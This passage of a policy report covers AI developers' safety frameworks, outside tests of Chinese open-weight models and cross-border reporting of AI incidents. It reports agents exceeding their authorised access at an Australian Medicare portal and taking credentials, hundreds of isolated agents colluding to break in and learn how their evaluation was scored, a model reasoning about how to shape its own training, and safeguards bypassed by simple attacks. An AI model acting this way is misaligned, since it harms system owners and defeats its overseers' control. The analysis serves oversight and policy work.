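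Galdon Clavell and Magaard would start by having development banks, aid agencies and foundations require an independent evaluation, and publication of the results, as a condition of funding an AI system. Experience with medicines offers some support for this approach, because manufacturers sought WHO prequalification largely to sell to aid purchasers. The requirement would not cover systems that governments pay for themselves. Brazil, for example, plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI through 2028, with less than 0.5% (about $21 million at most) for oversight and governance.

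## Safety frameworks among AI developers that came later

Government institutes test only some advanced models, often after their release, so developers do most of the early testing themselves. The leading firms publish their rules for this testing as safety frameworks. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered only those three companies. Later developers have since come under pressure to write their own, first from two voluntary pledges and then from law.

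### The Seoul and Chinese pledges

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to define thresholds beyond which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. The signatories also promised not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds.

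Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai, was the only Chinese firm among the original sixteen. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese firms. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced it.

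Both pledges ask companies to red-team their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures responsible for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese pledge has fuller requirements on securing data and critical infrastructure, and it specifically covers safety measures for open-source projects. The Seoul pledge concentrates on red lines and what a company will do on reaching one, and its signatories are supposed to name beforehand the point at which they would stop. A company could arguably red-team a model, disclose a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking the Chinese pledge.

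Singer suggests that Beijing saw red lines as too restrictive when it wanted AI to lift the economy. But the Chinese pledge, unlike the Seoul one, has the backing of a ministry. The industry alliance that organised it had produced an earlier pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that work became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so the 2024 pledge may matter more as a draft of regulation than as a promise.

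### Who has published a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks as of December 2025, ten months after the Seoul deadline. All twelve had signed the Seoul pledge, so the list omits eight of the twenty signatories, including Zhipu, France's Mistral and South Korea's Samsung.

Little had changed by the following summer. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and had seven experts grade nine companies. The index found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

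| Later developer | Pledge signed | Framework published | Overall safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Seoul | Yes | not graded |
| Naver (South Korea) | Seoul | Yes | not graded |
| xAI (United States) | Seoul | Yes | F |
| Mistral (France) | Seoul | No full framework | F |
| Z.ai (China) | Seoul and Chinese | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Chinese | No | D− |
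| DeepSeek (China) | Chinese | No | F |

The grades are averages of expert opinion, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between the later developers and the leaders is much larger. Among the leaders, Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

xAI's grade is a warning against counting frameworks. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded xAI's framework as published and "substantially implemented", relying on the company's own answers to a survey. Seven months later, the institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release. The company may have changed its practice in between, but more likely the survey answer was generous.

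The leading companies have also been revising the standard that later developers are expected to copy. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a red line, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A late entrant that adopted one of the leaders' 2024 frameworks would promise more than the leaders now do.

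### G42 and Naver on paper

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, is one of only six companies whose safety frameworks contain all nine elements METR looked for in its comparison, and the only one outside the United States and Britain. The elements include capability thresholds, protection of the model's weights, conditions for halting a release, and a commitment to bring out a model's full ability during tests.

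G42 watches for two dangerous abilities in its models, offensive hacking and helping people develop biological weapons. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a weapon, or help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. If a model crosses either threshold, G42 must add safeguards, and it commits to halting the model's release and further development if the safeguards are not ready.

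G42's two categories leave out risks that the leading developers include. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test whether a model could automate AI research, and Google DeepMind also includes the risk that a model resists its developers' control.

Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine, has a framework with five of the nine elements. It covers loss of control as well as misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons. It includes a schedule for evaluations and conditions for holding back a release. But METR found no capability thresholds in it, so an outsider cannot tell what test result would trigger those conditions. Naver also does not commit to eliciting a model's full ability.

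METR compared the companies' promises, but outsiders have had little opportunity to check whether G42 or Naver keeps them. Until 2026, the British institute published assessments only of American systems, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by a former State Department official. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has focused its foreign-model reports on China. As a result, there is more evidence about the behaviour of a Chinese company with no framework than about that of G42, which has a thorough one.

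### Z.ai without a framework

Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish thresholds but has not, so it has no public rule for when it would hold a model back. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called its deference to government guidance "complete passivity", but they also found Z.ai more open than other Chinese companies, with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. Unlike Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, it answered the institute's survey.

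Z.ai's practice changed noticeably during 2026. On 16 June it released GLM-5.2 with open weights and published benchmark results for the model's abilities, but none for hacking, resistance to attackers or refusal of dangerous requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time.

Two months later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find software vulnerabilities. This time it published hacking scores, including 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find known security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai also said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Axios said only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity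 Gains*, a newsletter item, listed access through subscriptions and a paid interface.

Z.ai had published nothing about hacking as of June, but in August it was staging a model's release because of concerns about hacking, though no law in Europe or America required it to. This was progress, but Z.ai set the length of the delay before it had finished testing and named no result that would have extended it. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

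The two weeks do not seem to have produced strong safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so their comparison needs an outside check. CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, also found GLM-5.3 exceptionally capable at hacking for an open-weight model.

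Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has published a framework with thresholds, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. The laboratory then applied it to other developers' models. The first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and strategic deception. It set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as intolerable levels, and none of the models tested crossed a red line. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February with harder tests in five areas. Chinese companies therefore have a domestic framework to copy, with tests already developed.

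### What outside testers found

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It first checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores, a sensible precaution after the parsing error in the International Network's pilot.

The results on safeguards were mixed. CAISI gave the model 30 requests for hacking help with a plainly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its rules. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software, step by step, without mentioning a bad motive, and the model refused none of them. Many legitimate security researchers do the same work, so refusing everything would also be a fault, but a criminal can get the same help by leaving out the motive.

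GLM-5.2 seems to have done worse in a test by the French non-profit SaferAI, where it refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The two results may be compatible if SaferAI's tasks were more like CAISI's ten attack-building tasks than CAISI's 30 malicious requests. A company that wanted to look safe could report only its results on the 30 requests, which is a reason for a framework to specify the test as well as the threshold.

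CAISI found one point in Z.ai's favour, GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking while it worked as an agent. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded, and the model held out longer against custom-made attacks than the other open-weight models tested, though not as long as American closed models.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on the 23rd. This was a week after the model became available and four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.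 In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

Moonshot then released the weights, TechInformed reported. The institutes had no power to delay the release, and their findings did not clearly justify a delay, since the model was well behind others already on the market. It is unknown what Moonshot would have done if the findings had been worse. By late October, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* carried the headline "Kimi curbs cyber offense", which suggests that the company tightened some safeguard after the release.

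Both institutes belong to governments that compete with China, and CAISI also grades Chinese models on their agreement with the Communist Party, which is more a political matter than a safety one. But Chinese testers have reached similar conclusions about safeguards. CAICT, the body that announced the domestic pledge, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it rated one as a controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk; the other two presumably did worse. A state-affiliated think tank also found that most coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, so buyers can't use them to choose safer models and developers aren't embarrassed by bad ones.

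According to the Just Security article, the US agency CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them.

Outside testers can also find risks that a framework doesn't cover. In October 2026, the British evaluation company Apollo Research was reading transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model sometimes reasoned about how its actions would affect its later training. For example, it considered that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in future. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the test scenarios did not mention training.

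In these cases the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developer wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals, and act on them after release. Højmark and Newman do not claim that GLM-5.3 does this, and they describe the reasoning as occasional. But a developer that ran only the tests G42's framework requires, for biological and hacking risks, would have had no reason to look for this reasoning.

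### The European Union's route

Unlike voluntary pledges, the EU's AI Act binds any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to document these models and publish a summary of their training data. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

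The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the law. The code's safety chapter comes close to making a safety framework compulsory. METR quotes the chapter's measure on thresholds, which requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Naver's framework has no capability thresholds, so it would not meet this requirement.

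Among later developers, Mistral, Germany's Aleph Alpha and Canada's Cohere were on the first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Meta, which is not a late entrant, refused to sign. Mistral could be complying with the code despite its F grade and lack of a full public framework, but the public cannot tell. The code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to reduce the risks.

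The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Three per cent of that is about $3 million, so the company's maximum fine would be €15 million, roughly a sixth of its revenue that year.

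California's law, SB 53, requires "large frontier developers" to write, follow and publish a framework. It defines them as companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which leaves out many late entrants. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and, if that continued, would first exceed $500 million in 2028. Alibaba's revenue is already far above the threshold.

The deadlines probably had some effect on larger companies. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Rising capabilities could also explain the timing. All five are American companies with large businesses in both the United States and Europe, and the institute's index records no comparable change at the Chinese developers, which had less to lose in Europe.

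### Staying out, or releasing only the weights

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, uploading a model's weights to a public site counts as putting the model on the EU market, so a developer that offers no service there can still fall under the EU's rules. The AI Act exempts free, open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk. If a developer's terms clearly exclude the EU, the duties pass to any company that builds the model into a product and sells it there.

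That last rule is reasonable in principle but hard to apply. A small European software company could have to evaluate the systemic risks of a model it did not train, without access to the training records. A company that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards against dangerous requests takes far less compute than that, so someone could strip them from an open model and repost it without taking on those duties.

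Open weights also undermine much of what a framework normally contains. The developer of a closed model can run filters on its own servers, block abusive customers and correct mistakes after release. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can leave out the filters, which is why CAISI describes its own results on refusals as a lower bound on misuse. Protecting the weights from theft, one of METR's nine elements, also becomes pointless. For an open-weight developer, safety depends almost entirely on the decision whether to release a model, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published no rule for that decision.

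The delay between closed and open models gives others some time to prepare, but it is getting shorter. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

China's government is best placed to stop a Chinese developer from releasing a model's weights. Since 2023 it has required a security assessment and registration for public generative AI services, although those checks deal mostly with content. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see officials moving towards a system in which companies release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Such a review would cover developers that the EU cannot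 reach, but it could protect China's security without doing much for other countries. Beijing also has strong reasons to keep most models open. Tech Policy Press points out that open release attracts investors and foreign users to companies that lack the chips to serve those users directly.

### Do buyers, hosts or chip suppliers ask for tests?

Aid purchasers got medicine makers to meet WHO's standards by refusing to buy medicines that didn't meet them. No large buyer or supplier in AI has imposed a comparable condition, though several could.

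Cloud companies are the obvious candidates to test open models for safety, because few businesses have the hardware to run the largest ones themselves. When Microsoft began hosting DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, it said it had tested the model. The Just Security article calls this the only time a major provider has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model. Amazon and Google have made no such claim for any Chinese model. Microsoft's documentation now states that models it does not sell directly, including the open Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves safety testing to the customer. The coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built Zhipu's models into their products.

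Developers can sometimes set conditions for the hosts instead. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. A large cloud company could in principle ask for test results in that negotiation, but it might have little leverage because its rivals also want the model.

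Governments use access to chips as leverage, but mainly for purposes other than safety. G42 is the best example among late entrants. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the company in April 2024 came with a binding agreement, backed by the American and Emirati governments, to develop AI securely and responsibly. G42 signed the Seoul pledge a month later and has since published its framework. Dependence on American chips and capital may well have encouraged these steps, though the main American concern was keeping the technology from China. Z.ai has no similar reason to comply. The American government has put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to companies considered a threat to national security, and passing a safety test would not get it removed.

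Import restrictions could work the same way. The Just Security article describes two American precedents. The 2024 ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software rested on Russia's legal power over the company, regardless of how well the product worked. A 2025 rule on connected vehicles covered a whole category of technology from China and Russia. If the United States barred Chinese models because of their origin, their developers would gain nothing by testing them more carefully.

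The article proposes an approach closer to the medicines model. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would work with American developers to write testing standards, which do not yet exist. Cloud companies and large customers would adopt them voluntarily, and the government would then write them into its contracts, as it did with an earlier standard for protecting sensitive information. The article estimates that a testing programme that includes regular evaluations of Chinese models would cost $60 million a year. This is a small sum compared with what governments spend on AI.

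### Would such conditions protect the incumbents?

Late entrants have good reason to suspect that safety conditions would mainly help the leading companies. Testing has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of revenue for a company with $105 million than for one with many billions. If American developers help write the standard, they will tend to choose tests that their own models pass. Some people who propose conditions are also open about having a second aim. The Just Security article that recommends testing standards also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to meeting them, includes ideological alignment with China among the things to measure, and urges the United States to "go on offense" against Chinese developers. A manager at Moonshot who read it would probably not conclude that better safeguards would give the company access to the American market.

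Open models also have uses that strict conditions could block. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, its staff used GLM-5.2 because guardrails stopped American models from helping, according to Axios. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. Another article in Just Security argues for regulating Chinese models instead of banning them. Moonshot denies the American allegation that it copied Kimi K3's abilities from an Anthropic model, and the article calls the allegation technically weak.

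Defenders of conditions can reply that the safety gap is real regardless of who benefits from pointing it out. Chinese testers have also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. American authorities have restricted the incumbents as well. The Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release in June 2026. A government institute can also test an open-weight model at its own expense.

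The reply is persuasive about testing but less so about exclusion. WHO prequalification helped late entrants because any factory that met the standard could sell to the same buyers. An AI standard would need to be just as open, with no criteria based on nationality or ideology and a passing score published in advance. Some Chinese companies seem open to some form of outside checking. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to a World Internet Conference report led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), which calls for shared ways to verify and compare companies' safety commitments. Alibaba Cloud could start by publishing a framework for others to check.

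## The Medicare portal breach and the reporting of AI incidents across borders

The model that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 was an experimental agent that OpenAI did not intend to release. Outsiders could not have examined it as they can Z.ai's models, which anyone can download. Australia is a rich country with its own AI safety institute and a seat in the International Network, but it found out about the breach only when OpenAI sent an email twelve weeks later.

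### From June to September

As part of the agent's training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked it to use published statistics to work out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent had trouble finding the figure and gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the Medicare public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had not authorised this access. The model also lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

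In November 2026 the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Most of the dates below come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an account of those documents in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. The details of the Signals Directorate's role and the entry for 22 September come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

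| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 88 |
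| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have learned of it | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The public learns of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese | 97 |

Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which is what the date still was in the United States.

OpenAI has apologised for the 29 days between its own record of the breach and its email. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more first, and had since learned that it is better to pass on partial information. Before that, OpenAI had gone up to 54 days without knowing what its own agent had done. It found out only because another break-in, at the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, prompted it to search its older records. A reporting deadline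 that starts when a developer discovers an incident would have shortened only the 29-day delay.

The Australian side lost time too. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and a weekend then passed before staff began to check whether the weakness was real. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met earlier in September.

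### What the agent obtained

Albanese first said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported. Later statements agree that the agent saw no individual's medical records, but they are less consistent on other points.

OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. Its public statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), corrected this. In the passage Gibson quotes, the company says the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the system. Marles had meanwhile told reporters that the system "has not been in any way compromised", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). That is hard to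 reconcile with the theft of credentials. His description of the impact as "relatively minor" is easier to defend, because the statistics were not about identifiable people and have since been made public.

The same statement described activity at three other sites:

- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model obtained configuration details and logs, but no individual's crime records.
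- At Victoria's health department, agents retrieved aggregate survey results. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this the department had meant to be accessible.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public already, and failed when they tried to get past access controls.

By the October hearing, the count had risen to at least five federal and state websites. The story had changed at least twice since the first notice, on the credentials and on the number of sites. These changes are a reason to investigate first, as OpenAI originally wanted, but a stronger reason to report early and send updates, since Services Australia could then have started changing its credentials in August.

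### Was anyone obliged to report it?

No official statement names a duty that OpenAI broke by waiting. Australia has laws on reporting ransom payments and privacy breaches, but neither requires the owner of an AI agent to tell a victim what the agent did. Under the *Cyber Security Act 2024*, a business that pays a ransom must tell the government within 72 hours (Parliament of Australia, *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*), but nobody paid one here. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation to report a serious breach of the personal information it holds. That duty would have fallen on Services Australia, and the agent took no personal information.

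It is still an open question whether the intrusion itself was a crime. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported in November that it was not clear whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether the company had escaped charges for that reason.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, which had designed and tested its incident procedures for malicious attacks. Officials were unsure whether an accidental breach by an AI agent was anything new, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI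 safety incidents within a fixed time, including cases where an agent merely misbehaves.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what it plans:

- a new AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents;
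- independent assessments of models by the AI Safety Institute;
- changes to the criminal law, possibly including an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

Little has changed legally so far, and legislation is not due until 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommends that officials consider a reporting rule but does not create one or set a start date. The planned standards would cover frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. But an agent can reach an Australian website from anywhere, so a developer with no Australian business could cause the same kind of incident and not be covered by the standards.

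Testing models and investigating incidents would take people, and Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" Officials in Bangladesh could ask the same question about staffing the country's seven planned regulators.

### What a weaker state would have learned

Neither Services Australia's round-the-clock cyber security centre nor the Signals Directorate noticed the agent in nearly three months. At the October hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). PM&C concludes from this that developers have the best view of how their models behave.

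A poorer country would therefore have received much the same first warning as Australia. OpenAI found the breach by searching its own records, and the same search would also have found a breach of a Kenyan or Bangladeshi website. The company told Australia through a generic inbox and did not contact its government, even though it was seeking business there, so there is no reason to think Australia was told sooner because it is wealthy.

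The differences would have begun once the email arrived. Somebody had to read it and tell it apart from spam and false alarms. Services Australia then had its own penetration testers, who try to break into systems to find flaws, confirm the weakness. An agency without such people would have had to rely on OpenAI's account or ask another country for help, as The Gambia did with its syrups. It would also have had trouble spotting the error about credentials if OpenAI had not corrected it.

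Australia could then make OpenAI explain itself. Albanese complained to Altman personally, and a parliamentary committee questioned Kwon, who had flown in from the United States. OpenAI published an apology to Australians and set up an Australian taskforce. The company says it has informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. Most of these organisations probably had no parliament to question OpenAI on their behalf. A weak regulator that received the same five-paragraph email might never have learned anything more about the incident.

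### The rules in Europe and California, and the OECD's format

Australia's planned law would join a few existing rules, none of which was written mainly to warn a foreign government that a model has caused harm on its territory.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must affected foreign governments be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
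| EU code of practice | The same, sorted by type of harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after the developer becomes aware | The same | No |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police | No |
| OECD common reporting format | None of its own | None | Whoever adopts the format | No |

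The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company that signs the code of practice has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The first report can be short, but the company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. This schedule would have suited the Medicare case well, because OpenAI's facts were incomplete in August and partly wrong in September.

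The European rules probably did not cover the case, though. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and this was an internal model in an experiment that involved no European system. If the five-day deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia, but the report would have gone to Brussels.

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information, such as an incident report, with regulators in Australia or any other country if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The FDA must meet a similar condition before it sends unredacted inspection reports abroad. In both cases, a regulator with a dozen seconded officials and no secure systems would struggle to qualify, although it might need the information most.

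California's definition is narrower. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach hurt nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. Although OpenAI is based in California, the law would probably not have required it to report the breach even to the state.

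SB 53's reporting duty covers more developers than its duty to publish a framework. It applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue, so a late entrant could fall under it. But only companies with revenue above $500 million face the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From January 2027 it must also publish an anonymized summary each year. A foreign government could learn of an incident from that summary but might not be able to tell that it had happened in its own country.

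The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, takes another approach in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). It lists 29 items of information that an incident report can contain, including the type of harm, who suffered it and which system was involved. Seven of the items are mandatory in any report that uses the format, but nobody is obliged to report. Two governments that used the format could compare their cases, and a small agency could adopt it instead of designing its own. A common dossier format probably helped East Africa's medicines regulators in a similar way. VigiBase, WHO's drug-safety database, also depends on compatible reports, but its members have agreed to send them in regularly. No government has made that promise to the OECD about AI incidents.

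### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, they agreed to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate".

The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company could find a breach in August, report it in September and claim to have kept its commitment. Without a common limit, it could also decide that an incident involving a few files of aggregate statistics was not serious. Australia might then have received no alert, and the government's own description of the impact as minor would have supported the company's decision.

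Another gap is that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Only six governments take part, so most countries have nobody in the arrangement who has promised to warn them. WHO's alerts about medicines are public, so Pakistan's regulator could act on the Gambian syrup warning without joining a group or signing a confidentiality agreement. A private exchange would help member countries, and it would be more useful to other countries if the signatories also published a version of each alert.

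### What developers disclose voluntarily

Few reporting duties are in force, so most of what governments know about misbehaving agents comes from companies that chose to publish it. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. It is not clear how these relate to the 100 or more organisations OpenAI has informed, because one case can affect several organisations and some cases may have stayed inside the company. Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its agents at other organisations. It told the Australian inquiry that it had searched for unauthorised activity on Australian government systems and found none.

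Both companies decide which records to search and which findings count as cases, so an outside investigation is more useful than a longer list of cases. For example, METR, the research group that compares safety frameworks, investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. It reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive appeared to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers, which would have been the obvious explanation.

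How to prevent a repeat depends on what the agents seek. A developer can store the answers somewhere safer if those are the target. But if agents seek to learn how they are being graded and can organise themselves to find out, the developer has to examine their communications and what its training rewards. An email to Hugging Face about the stolen access would have contained none of this information. METR's inquiry was brief, however, and an outsider can do such work only if the developer hands over its records. No law gives Hugging Face or the Australian government the right to appoint its own investigator.

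The later developers appear to have published nothing comparable to OpenAI's list. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Z.ai with some useful procedures for responding to incidents, but these don't inform other countries about what has gone wrong. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents to Chinese authorities, within four hours in many cases and one hour for critical infrastructure. The rules mainly concern harm to the operator's own network and don't clearly cover an agent that leaves a Chinese company's servers and enters someone else's.

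These companies may be silent because they have not looked for incidents, so their silence does not mean that their agents have behaved well. Looking is expensive. In the week before the October hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to go through about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 dedicated processors. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue in 210 days. Z.ai presumably has far fewer records to search, but it also has far less money to spend on searching them.

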